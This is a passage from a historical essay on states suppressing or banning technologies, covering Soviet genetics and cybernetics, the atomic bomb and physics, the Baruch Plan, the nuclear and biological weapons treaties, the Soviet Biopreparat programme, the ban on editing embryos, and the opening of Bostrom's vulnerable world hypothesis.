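The most precise figure for the dismissals is 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, in the autumn of 1948 alone. Borinskaya and colleagues take it from the geneticist Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an Academy commission on the history of Soviet genetics. Strunnikov also wrote that "several thousands" lost their jobs, were demoted or had to give up leading positions after the session. This round estimate is much less reliable, because it was published more than fifty years later and counts people who lost a title together with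 people who lost their livelihood. Popular accounts often give a figure of 3,000 biologists dismissed or imprisoned, which is more exact than the evidence supports.

Most of the known deaths came before the 1948 session, and nobody has a full count of them. At Vavilov's plant institute, at least 10 leading researchers were shot or died in prison, 12 spent many years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs after his arrest. Borinskaya and colleagues call this list far from complete. After the 1948 session, at least three biologists killed themselves.

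### Recovery and cost

Some genetics continued under another name. Pavel Lukyanenko, a student of Vavilov's, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat, and he told the 1948 session that he had followed Michurin.

The ban weakened after Stalin's death. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter asking the party to end Lysenko's control of biology. Physics institutes set up genetics laboratories in 1956 and 1957, and the Institute of Cytology and Genetics opened in Novosibirsk. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History therefore exaggerates when it says that all genetic research stopped until the mid-1960s. But Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, also believed Lysenko's promises and kept him as an adviser. Genetics returned fully to education and research only after the party leadership removed Khrushchev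 in October 1964. The man who had chaired the 1948 session then ran the agricultural academy until 1978, and an unspoken ban on criticising Lysenko lasted into the 1980s.

The Soviet Union suppressed genetics just as molecular biology was developing abroad. James Watson and Francis Crick described the double helix of DNA in 1953, while Soviet students were being taught that genes did not exist. Borinskaya and colleagues think the damage persists, because several generations of biologists trained under Lysenko's followers. The loss is hard to quantify because the purges and the war also killed biologists, and collective farming kept harvests low whatever seed the farms used. When the state began to rebuild the field, its scientists could read two decades of foreign research, and a secret biological weapons programme later gave the military its own reason to fund molecular biology.

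Stalin wanted more grain quickly, and Lysenko promised it. Stalin suppressed genetics because he thought Lysenko's science was more productive, not to hold technology back. A government eager for progress could make the same mistake. By contrast, the ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model blocks an innovation because it would work and make other people powerful.

### Cybernetics without the name

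Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced it in a 1948 book that compared the brain to a computer. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015) reports that in May 1950 the science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette* mocked American enthusiasm for computers after seeing a *Time* cover that asked whether man could build a superman. Other writers soon called cybernetics a "modish pseudo-science", a phrase that Gerovitch discusses in *Russian Scandals* (2001). They objected that it reduced society to a mechanism and aimed to replace class-conscious workers with obedient machines.

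T-invariant (2023) points out that Lysenko's followers were academics who wanted the geneticists' posts, whereas no group of scientists stood to gain posts by attacking cybernetics. Most of those who did attack it were journalists, philosophers and psychologists who needed an American target.

Meanwhile, the government was building computers as fast as it could. *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) describes two slogans that Soviet scientists had to obey at the same time, to "overtake and surpass" Western science and to "criticize and destroy" it. Computer designers managed this by separating the machine from the theory. They let critics denounce comparisons between brains and computers, and presented their own work as plain calculation. Some scientists, including two builders of the first Soviet computer, condemned Wiener in print while using his ideas in their research,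 according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*.

Twelve designers and 15 technicians built that computer, the MESM, with little support, and it started work in Kiev in December 1951. It was immediately used for urgent military calculations, and mathematicians travelled from Moscow to use it for work on nuclear weapons and missiles. By then the leadership had recognized the value of computers. A secret decree of January 1950 had ordered two large machines, and by April 1952 the laboratory building one of them had almost 150 staff. The anti-cybernetics campaign took place in the same years.

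Gerovitch finds that the separation confined Soviet computing mostly to mathematical physics and ruled out models of living things or societies, while the military took so much machine time that little remained for civilians. Rivals abroad forced the Soviet state to keep computers, but it used them for a narrow range of purposes.

In 1955 the mathematician Sergei Sobolev, who had overseen calculations for the atomic bomb, published a defence of cybernetics in a leading philosophy journal with two colleagues, one of them an army engineer. By the early 1960s cybernetics was officially "science in the service of communism". Computers were never in danger, because the military needed them. Military need less fully explains the rehabilitation of the theory, which Gerovitch's book *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* links to the looser politics of the Khrushchev years.

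### Did the bomb save physics?

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. According to the New York Review of Books, he let its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, have anything he asked for, and the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied details of the American design. Stolen plans would have been of little use without people who understood them, and *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) stresses how good Soviet nuclear physics had been before the war. By the end of 1948 the agency in charge employed 55,000 people, not counting construction workers. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. American estimates of when the test would come had varied widely, and Holloway (1996) notes that the United States' system for detecting distant tests was ready only just in time.

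The historian David Holloway, in Gerovitch's summary of his work, calls the closed weapons laboratories "islands of intellectual autonomy". The state relaxed its political controls there, and physicists could argue freely. A totalitarian government can evidently allow free discussion among a few thousand people in closed facilities when it needs the results.

Outside the bomb project, physics seemed likely to be suppressed as genetics had been. Critics had long complained that relativity and quantum mechanics were "idealist", meaning that they made reality depend on the observer and so contradicted Marxist materialism. Physicists at Moscow University, who resented the better-funded Academy of Sciences, took up the complaint after Lysenko's victory. A committee spent three months and 41 sessions preparing a national conference for 600 people, which was due to open on 21 March 1949 but never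 met. The draft resolution accused some of the country's best physicists, including Lev Landau and Pyotr Kapitsa, of servility to the West or a lack of patriotism.

According to the popular explanation, Lavrenty Beria, the political head of the bomb project, asked Kurchatov whether physics should get rid of relativity and quantum mechanics. Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on both. Beria told Stalin, and Stalin cancelled the conference. Holloway accepts the story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), and Borinskaya and colleagues also attribute the cancellation to the military value of nuclear research.

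But the story rests on what physicists remembered long afterwards, and no document confirms it. The surviving papers show that the Central Committee's secretariat postponed the conference on 9 April, after an official advised that the preparations were inadequate, and that nobody ever set a new date. They do not mention Beria or Stalin. Kurchatov had not yet given Stalin the bomb, as his first test was still five months away. The committee's draft resolution also attacked people more than theories, and it did not propose a ban on quantum mechanics. Had the conference gone ahead, several Academy physicists would probably have lost influence or their posts.

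Historians disagree about how far the bomb explains why physics fared better than biology. Nikolai Krementsov attributes the difference to how much each field mattered to the Cold War. Alexei Kojevnikov credits the physicists' "skill – or luck" in Stalinist politics, and Paul Josephson sees sudden reversals of fortune as part of an arbitrary system. Gerovitch sets out all three views. Ichikawa, in *Soviet Physicists during the War*, warns against overstating the role of ideology in a quarrel among physicists that also grew out of wartime jealousies and material grievances.

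Vizgin (1999) argues in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* that physicists used their importance to the weapons programme as protection throughout the 1940s and 1950s. This is the best case that the bomb protected physicists, and it does not depend on the Beria anecdote. It seems right to me, though the protection was not reliable. Time reported in those years that Soviet physicists had been left alone while the country struggled to build a bomb, but that the press had begun to attack them as well.

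### Stagnation that nobody ordered

The Soviet state suppressed few technologies deliberately. It held back far more by accident, through the way it ran its factories.

A Soviet factory manager received output targets from a ministry and earned a large part of his income as a bonus for meeting them. Suppose his factory makes 100 units a year, exactly its target, and he earns a salary of 100 and a bonus of 30. New machinery would raise annual output to 120, but installing it would stop production for two months. In the first year he would make only 83 units and lose the bonus. The ministry would then raise his target to 120, so he would have to make more to earn the same 130. Over five years he would earn 620 with the new machinery and 650 without it, which gives him a reason not to install it, even though the country would get about 563 units instead of 500.

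Economists call this raising of targets the ratchet effect, and it led managers to conceal what their factories could do. New processes were also hard to supply, because they needed parts that were in nobody's plan. The government did offer special rewards for innovation, but in *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976), Joseph Berliner judged them too small to cover the risk. He also thought Soviet factories lacked a threat that firms face in a market economy, that of losing customers to a competitor that adopts a better process. He called this threat the "invisible foot". A Soviet factory had no such competitor and would almost never close.

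The Soviet Union, for example, was one of the first countries to cast steel in a continuous strand, which saves energy and metal, and it had industrial plants doing so in the 1950s. But by the late 1980s it made less than a fifth of its steel that way, while Japan made more than nine-tenths.

Weapons were partly an exception. Aircraft design bureaus competed for orders, and the armed forces kept inspectors in the factories who could reject bad work. The generals also had an outside standard, because they had to compare their equipment with American equipment.

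Frey (2025) argues more broadly in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that central bureaucracies do well at catching up because they know what they are trying to copy and can check progress against it. At the frontier, nobody knows which approach will work, so it helps to have many people trying different ones. Khrushchev founded Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow, as an answer to Silicon Valley. Engineers in California moved between start-ups that were running rival experiments, while officials in Moscow directed the work at Zelenograd. The Soviet Union missed the computer revolution despite having plenty of good scientists.

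The copied bomb fits this account well, but Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, fits it less well. The Soviet Union had no foreign satellite to imitate in 1957, though rocketry did give its planners a clear goal. Frey finds the same weakness in Japan, France and Italy once they had caught up with American industry, so it is a weakness of central coordination in general, not just of dictatorships. His extension of the argument to AI is less convincing. Part of his evidence is that large language models scored about 5 per cent on the ARC reasoning test, but the ARC Prize Foundation, in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), reported a score of 97.5 per cent on the first version of that test.

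### Cambodia and North Korea

The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia as Democratic Kampuchea from April 1975 to January 1979, went further in dismantling technical life than Stalin attempted. They emptied the capital, Phnom Penh, of some 2 million people within days. They abolished money, shut the schools and most hospitals, cut off the post and telephones, and killed many of the educated. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died, out of roughly 8 million.

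Even the Khmer Rouge did not reject technology in principle. Their 1976 economic plan called for three tonnes of rice per hectare, several times what many fields had produced, and for rice exports to pay for machines and eventually heavy industry. They kept radios, artillery and Chinese advisers. They destroyed the country's technical skills because they believed revolutionary labour could replace them.

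Vietnam invaded Kampuchea in December 1978 with more than 100,000 troops and took Phnom Penh in about two weeks. The Khmer Rouge had wrecked their own economy and were overthrown by a stronger neighbour, but they had also spent much of the previous two years raiding Vietnamese villages. An equally poor Kampuchea that left Vietnam alone might have lasted much longer, so the invasion is not a simple case of external competition.

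North Korea has lasted since 1948, and it chooses its technologies carefully. Ordinary people cannot use the internet, only a closed domestic network. Radios receive state stations. Several million people have mobile phones, but researchers who took apart North Korean devices found software that rejects files without a government signature and takes screenshots the user cannot delete. Under a 2020 law, distributing South Korean films can be punished by death. The same government tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads. It also trains hackers, whom the FBI blamed for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025.

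Assadi used North Korea to show that a few weapons can make a poor state secure. A regime can also redesign a technology it fears instead of banning it, as North Korea did with phones. A phone that reports on its owner is more useful to the government than no phone, but North Korea can sell such phones only because foreign firms make the parts.

### Do rivals decide what survives?

The Soviet record only partly supports the rule these cases suggest, that totalitarian states suppress whatever their rivals do not force them to keep. Linguistics fits the rule poorly. A radical Marxist doctrine had dominated the field for years, but in 1950 Stalin himself intervened to restore the traditional comparative method, which had no military use.

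| Field | Use against rivals, as Soviet leaders saw it | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics | Obvious after Hiroshima | Paid for it lavishly and dropped the 1949 conference |
| Digital computers | Obvious by 1950 | Built them, mainly for the military |
| Genetics | Slow and disputed | Outlawed it in 1948, restored it fully after 1964 |
| Cybernetic theory | Doubtful | Denounced it, then praised it within about ten years |
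| Comparative linguistics | None | Restored it in 1950 |

Genetics is a bigger problem for the rule. By the 1940s most American maize came from hybrid seed that geneticists had helped to develop, so the Soviet Union was giving up something that visibly benefited a rival. Soviet leaders could misjudge its value because farming results were easy to fake. A test shows whether a bomb works, but Lysenko could report false yields, blame saboteurs for poor harvests and ask for more time. Competition with rivals seems to protect a technology when rulers can quickly see what they would lose by giving it up.

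The Soviet Union made televisions and refrigerators, often badly, without any foreign threat forcing it to, so the rule is also wrong to treat suppression as the default. The state suppressed a field when someone with access to power wanted that, such as a competitor for posts or an ideologist in need of a target, and most fields had no such opponent.

All of these states had rivals, and it is unclear whether they would have suppressed more or less science without them. Stalin would have had less reason to build a bomb or to protect the physicists. But much of the motive for persecution also came from the Cold War. Geneticists were suspect partly because they agreed with Americans, and nobody could have accused them of servility to the West if there had been no West. A world regime might still accuse its own citizens of treason, as Stalin did in the 1930s.

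The clearest loss would be a standard of comparison. In September 1950 the head of the Moscow computer institute, Mikhail Lavrentyev, told his staff they were 10 to 15 years behind the Americans and showed them photographs of an American machine to prove it. A world planning ministry would have no foreign machines to compare with its own, so its factories could fall just as far short of what was possible and its officials would have no easy way to find out.

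## International control of nuclear and biological weapons

Ming, Tokugawa and Soviet rulers restricted technology within their own borders. Since 1945, rival states have also tried to ban a few technologies worldwide by agreement. Bess (2022), in *Planet in Peril*, argues that competition among sovereign states has defeated such efforts, because each government fears being at the mercy of a rival that builds the technology first. This seems too pessimistic about nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Still, it is hard to find a government that badly wanted nuclear weapons and gave them up because of a treaty alone.

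### An authority to own the dangerous work

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to propose a policy for controlling them. The committee turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. One of them was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the others largely followed his lead. They finished *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in March.

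The Acheson–Lilienthal Report (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority, attached to the United Nations, which alone could mine uranium and thorium, run the plants that produce bomb material and study atomic explosives. Countries could still run research reactors, use medical isotopes and eventually build power stations, all under licence and with fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants thought that promises not to build bombs, checked by inspectors, would not provide adequate security. The same reactor can make plutonium for peaceful or military use, so an inspector would have to work out what its owners intended.

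A monopoly would make cheating easier to detect. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* adds, in its chapter on the Authority's functions, that a secret effort from mine to bomb would involve so many large and unusual installations that no country could hide it.

Modern figures support doubts about inspecting lawful plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A large plant can extract about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. If its measurements are off by 1 per cent, 80 kilograms, or enough for about ten bombs, could disappear each year without the measurements revealing it. Inspectors also rely on cameras and seals, but checking that no such plant existed would be far simpler.

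The Authority would have done its own weapons research, so that it would be the first to learn of any new route to a bomb. It would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that none would gain a decisive lead if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

Two of the plan's technical assumptions were wrong. The consultants expected to "denature" fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is not technically possible. The consultants also believed that rich deposits of uranium and thorium lay in relatively few places. By the 1950s uranium had proved much more common, and Summerscales (2026) concludes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that controlling the mines was no longer workable. The Authority would have started with strong control over the ore,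 then had to extend that control to new deposits around the world.

### What Baruch added

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He kept most of the consultants' scheme but left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

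Baruch's main addition to the consultants' plan was punishment. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had left enforcement out because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June, Baruch (1946) demanded "condign punishments" for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also insisted that no country could use its veto to protect a violator. Otherwise, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could have used its veto under the United Nations Charter to block its own punishment.

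Baruch worried about how little time there would be. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could make a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A long debate in the Security Council might use up much of that time.

Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only once the system of control was working. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that this order required too much of the Soviet Union. He wrote that the Soviets had only two cards to play: American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium deposits. They would have to show both at the start, and the Americans could then decide whether to go on with the game.

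Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other members could declare war on it whether or not the Security Council had voted. Their objection is persuasive. Baruch wanted punishment to be certain, but the Authority would have had no army to punish a country the size of the Soviet Union. It would have owned one industry worldwide, as a world state might, but relied on its members for force.

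### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of its taking effect. They would discuss how to ensure compliance only after that. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws, including violations by its own government.

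The Commission voted on the Baruch Plan on 30 December 1946. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that ten countries voted for it and that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Some later accounts put the vote a day later or in the Security Council, but Kihss wrote on the day and gave the time as 3.27 p.m. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and by early 1947 it had failed.

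Kihss thought the two sides were close. The Soviet Union had accepted that inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority vote, and he described the veto over punishment as the only major disagreement. Soviet documents make the concession look tactical. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes telegrams in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding international control to the Soviet proposals because the Americans were attacking its absence. Stalin, who had ordered a Soviet bomb built more than a year before, approved. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

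### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each strong enough to produce it. The hardest to remove was a conflict between transparency and security. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to their air force. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without any outside control. The aide concluded that even an American halt to bomb production would not persuade the Soviet Union to accept inspectors.

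American officials were hardly more eager for international control. They had sent most of their soldiers home and counted on the bomb to deter the Red Army in Europe. Many also expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they saw little reason to give it up. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next year.

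Zaidi and Dafoe think that saving the Baruch Plan would have taken something drastic, such as Stalin's early death, a rough military balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, or successful coercion. Better diplomacy would probably not have been enough. Some Americans proposed coercion. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot suggested an ultimatum under which the Soviet Union would accept the plan or have its atomic plants bombed. If the United States had carried out this threat, it would have been acting much like a world state. But Truman's government lacked public support for another war and had little idea where the Soviet plants were.

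### What the later nuclear treaties limited

Governments then accepted weaker controls. President Dwight Eisenhower offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power if they promised not to build weapons, and his offer led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The Agency inspects plants but does not own them, the arrangement Oppenheimer and his colleagues had rejected. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

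The first treaties to restrain the technology itself limited testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could easily detect them. They kept the right to test underground, and most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty. Radioactive fallout fell sharply, but countries continued to design nuclear weapons.

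The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It has never legally taken effect, because nine of the countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. Even so, North Korea is the only country that has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century. The treaty's earthquake sensors detected its first test, in 2006, although the explosion was equivalent to less than a thousand tonnes of TNT.

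A ban on testing slows weapons development more than any other nuclear agreement has. A country can build a simple bomb without a test, as the Americans did with the uranium bomb they dropped on Hiroshima, but it would struggle to trust an untested hydrogen warhead small enough for a missile. The countries that stopped testing last century can still maintain and modify their weapons using computers and old test data, so the ban restrains them only mildly, which may be why they have accepted it.

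The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, restricts who may have nuclear weapons. It recognises five nuclear powers, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and every other member promises not to acquire the weapons. In return, members may develop civilian nuclear energy, and the five agree to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty does not limit how many weapons the five may build or how advanced those weapons may become. It also does not forbid other members from enriching uranium for fuel, although the same machines can enrich it for bombs. Members can leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

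American pressure is part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. South Korea depended on American troops, and it dropped its weapons programme in the 1970s after the United States threatened to reconsider the alliance. Taiwan shut down a secret programme in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist fled to the United States with evidence of it. Both could give up a bomb more easily because a nuclear power already had reason to defend them. A dominant state can therefore enforce a ban on allies that need its protection, but it does not have this leverage over its enemies.

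*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. It estimates that they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, down from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Military stockpiles had grown by roughly 130 warheads in a year, to about 9,745, but the total fell slightly because it also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

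The agreements have weakened recently. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In May, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for the third time in a row to agree on a review of the treaty, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran, a member whose nuclear sites Israel and the United States had bombed in June 2025. The treaty remains in force without an agreed review, but the bombing suggests that Israel and the United States did not trust inspection to be enough.

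### A convention without inspectors

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969, partly because he thought nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent. Secret weapons had also become unpopular after an accident in March 1968, when about 6,000 sheep died near an army proving ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas. The press and Congress took up the story.

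The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Soviet Union signed at once and became one of the treaty's three official custodians, along with the United States and Britain.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto, as the Soviet Union did. The convention therefore lacks both safeguards in the Baruch Plan, which called for inspections and for punishments that no country could veto. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because laboratories that make vaccines also grow dangerous germs, and few governments thought the weapons useful enough to make inspection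 worth the trouble.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), attribute much of this decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who told the leadership that Western genetic engineering would soon produce new weapons. He also hoped that military money would revive Soviet molecular biology, which had not recovered from Lysenko's campaign against genetics. Scientists at Biopreparat worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to make bacteria that antibiotics could not kill.

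The best-known figures for Biopreparat's size come from Ken Alibek, its former deputy head. He said it had more than 30,000 employees at some 40 sites, and that the whole Soviet biological weapons programme, including military laboratories, had about 60,000. He also wrote that a single factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. Specialists doubt some of Alibek's more dramatic stories, and his totals are estimates, but other participants and later visits to the sites confirm that the programme was enormous. It was much larger after the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons than before.

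### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB took away the hospital records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and autopsy notes, which later showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

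American intelligence suspected within months that the anthrax had come from the laboratory but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat plausible. One of them was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped to persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) describes how they mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The team calculated that the cloud might have contained less than a gram of spores.

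By then, insiders had exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described its work on plague. The British and American governments had seen some of the buildings from satellites without knowing what they were for. They pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 he let their experts visit four sites. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and he ordered an end to the offensive programme. Russia has never let foreign inspectors into some of its military laboratories.

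For about fifteen years, the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons workforce as large as a small city's from its treaty partners. An American programme of that size would have needed money from Congress and recruits from universities, and somebody would probably have talked to a newspaper. The sheep deaths in Utah became a national scandal, while Soviet officials blamed the human deaths in Sverdlovsk on bad meat for thirteen years. A closed state is therefore the hardest party to hold to a ban. The more tightly it controls its own people, the less its partners can learn without sending inspectors, and it has strong reasons to refuse them.

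Secrecy also misled the Soviet side. Alibek's superiors had told him that the Americans were secretly doing the same work, and he believed it until he toured the American sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned or converted. Soviet officials were lying about their own treaty obligations, so they readily assumed that everyone else was too.

Inspectors can help, but a determined closed state can resist them for years. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was inspected regularly throughout the 1980s, while it built a secret weapons programme at undeclared sites. After losing the Gulf War in 1991, it had to accept inspectors with far greater powers. They still needed four years to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological weapons, and Iraq made a full admission only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

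### The ban on editing embryos

Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap method for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Most countries with rules on the subject already forbade it. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Baylis and colleagues found policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five with exceptions, and no country explicitly allowed it.

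In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene the virus usually needs to enter human cells. Neither girl received the natural variant known to protect people, and one kept a working copy of the gene. Doctors could already safely prevent the father from infecting his children, so the girls ran the risks of editing for very little benefit. A third child from an edited embryo was born the next year.

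He Jiankui had expected praise, but scientists in China and abroad condemned him almost unanimously. Chinese guidelines had banned pregnancies with edited embryos since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally and accused his team of forging ethics documents. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a crime, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to research.

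The case shows that detection is weak. He used an ordinary fertility clinic and a small team, and the world learned of the twins because he was preparing to publicise them and a journalist found his entry in a trial registry. A more discreet doctor might have escaped notice. The prohibition depends largely on biologists wanting to publish, and on the fear that journals, employers and funders would punish them for breaking it.

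Commercial interest has grown since then. In 2025, American investors backed several start-ups that hoped to edit embryos, including Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, which raised about $30 million. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. The company said it was doing only laboratory research and would not go further unless that proved safe. In May 2025, three professional and industry bodies for gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium, which would have an end date, unlike the bans that the AI researcher Matthew Barnett fears would become permanent. The national bans were still in place at the start of 2026. The American ban is fragile because it depends on a clause that Congress has attached to each year's budget since 2015. Without that clause, regulators could consider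 an application.

### What made each ban easier or harder

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Germline editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Large and distinctive | Much like vaccine factories | Ordinary fertility clinics |
| Materials | Very hard to produce | Germs that occur in nature and multiply | Cheap and widely sold |
| Military value | Very high | Disputed | None in the near term |
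| Commercial value | High for reactors | High for the underlying biology | Possibly high |
| Moral revulsion | Strong against use, weaker against ownership | Strong | Strong, though some investors do not share it |
| Known breaches | Several secret programmes, one of which produced a bomb | A huge Soviet programme and some smaller ones | One scientist, three children |

A ban is easier to check when a technology requires visible facilities and scarce materials, but governments may still not want one. Nuclear weapons are the easiest of the three to detect, yet nine countries have them because they are so valuable to a state with enemies. Germline editing is among the easiest things to hide, yet only one person is known to have broken the ban. Armies have no use for it yet, and almost everyone who could do it would have risked their career. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan for lessons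 about governing powerful new technologies such as AI, point out that AI would be harder to verify than nuclear technology and already has great commercial value.

Moral revulsion restrains people most when they have to answer to others. It helped lead Nixon to give up biological weapons, and it turned almost all of He Jiankui's fellow scientists against him. It had little effect inside Biopreparat, because few outsiders knew of the work and the people doing it had official approval. Revulsion also tends to be directed at particular uses of a weapon, so many people who would be horrified by a nuclear attack are content for their government to own nuclear weapons.

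A technology's commercial value usually makes a ban harder to enforce because cheats can hide behind lawful activity, as the Soviet Union's Biopreparat did behind vaccine production. But commercial value can also give a government a reason to comply. A country that wants foreign reactors and fuel risks losing access to them if inspectors catch it cheating, whereas the Soviet Union stood to lose nothing comparable by violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

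Bans also held better where people had a lawful substitute for what they gave up. Nixon could renounce biological weapons because he kept nuclear weapons, and South Korea could give up pursuing nuclear weapons because it had an American ally. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few need gene editing. Stalin had no substitute for his own atomic bomb in 1946, and Baruch could offer him only the protection of an international Authority that had no troops.

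## Bostrom's proposal of universal surveillance in a vulnerable world

International control of nuclear weapons has relied on the lucky fact that bomb material is very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if people invented an equally destructive weapon that anyone could make at home. He argues that civilisation could reliably survive such an invention only if states could watch everyone on Earth. He doesn't say they should start doing so, although critics have often read him that way.

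### The urn of inventions

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a large urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot uninvent a technology.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He sets this threshold well below extinction because even people who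 hate surveillance might accept it to prevent devastation on this scale.

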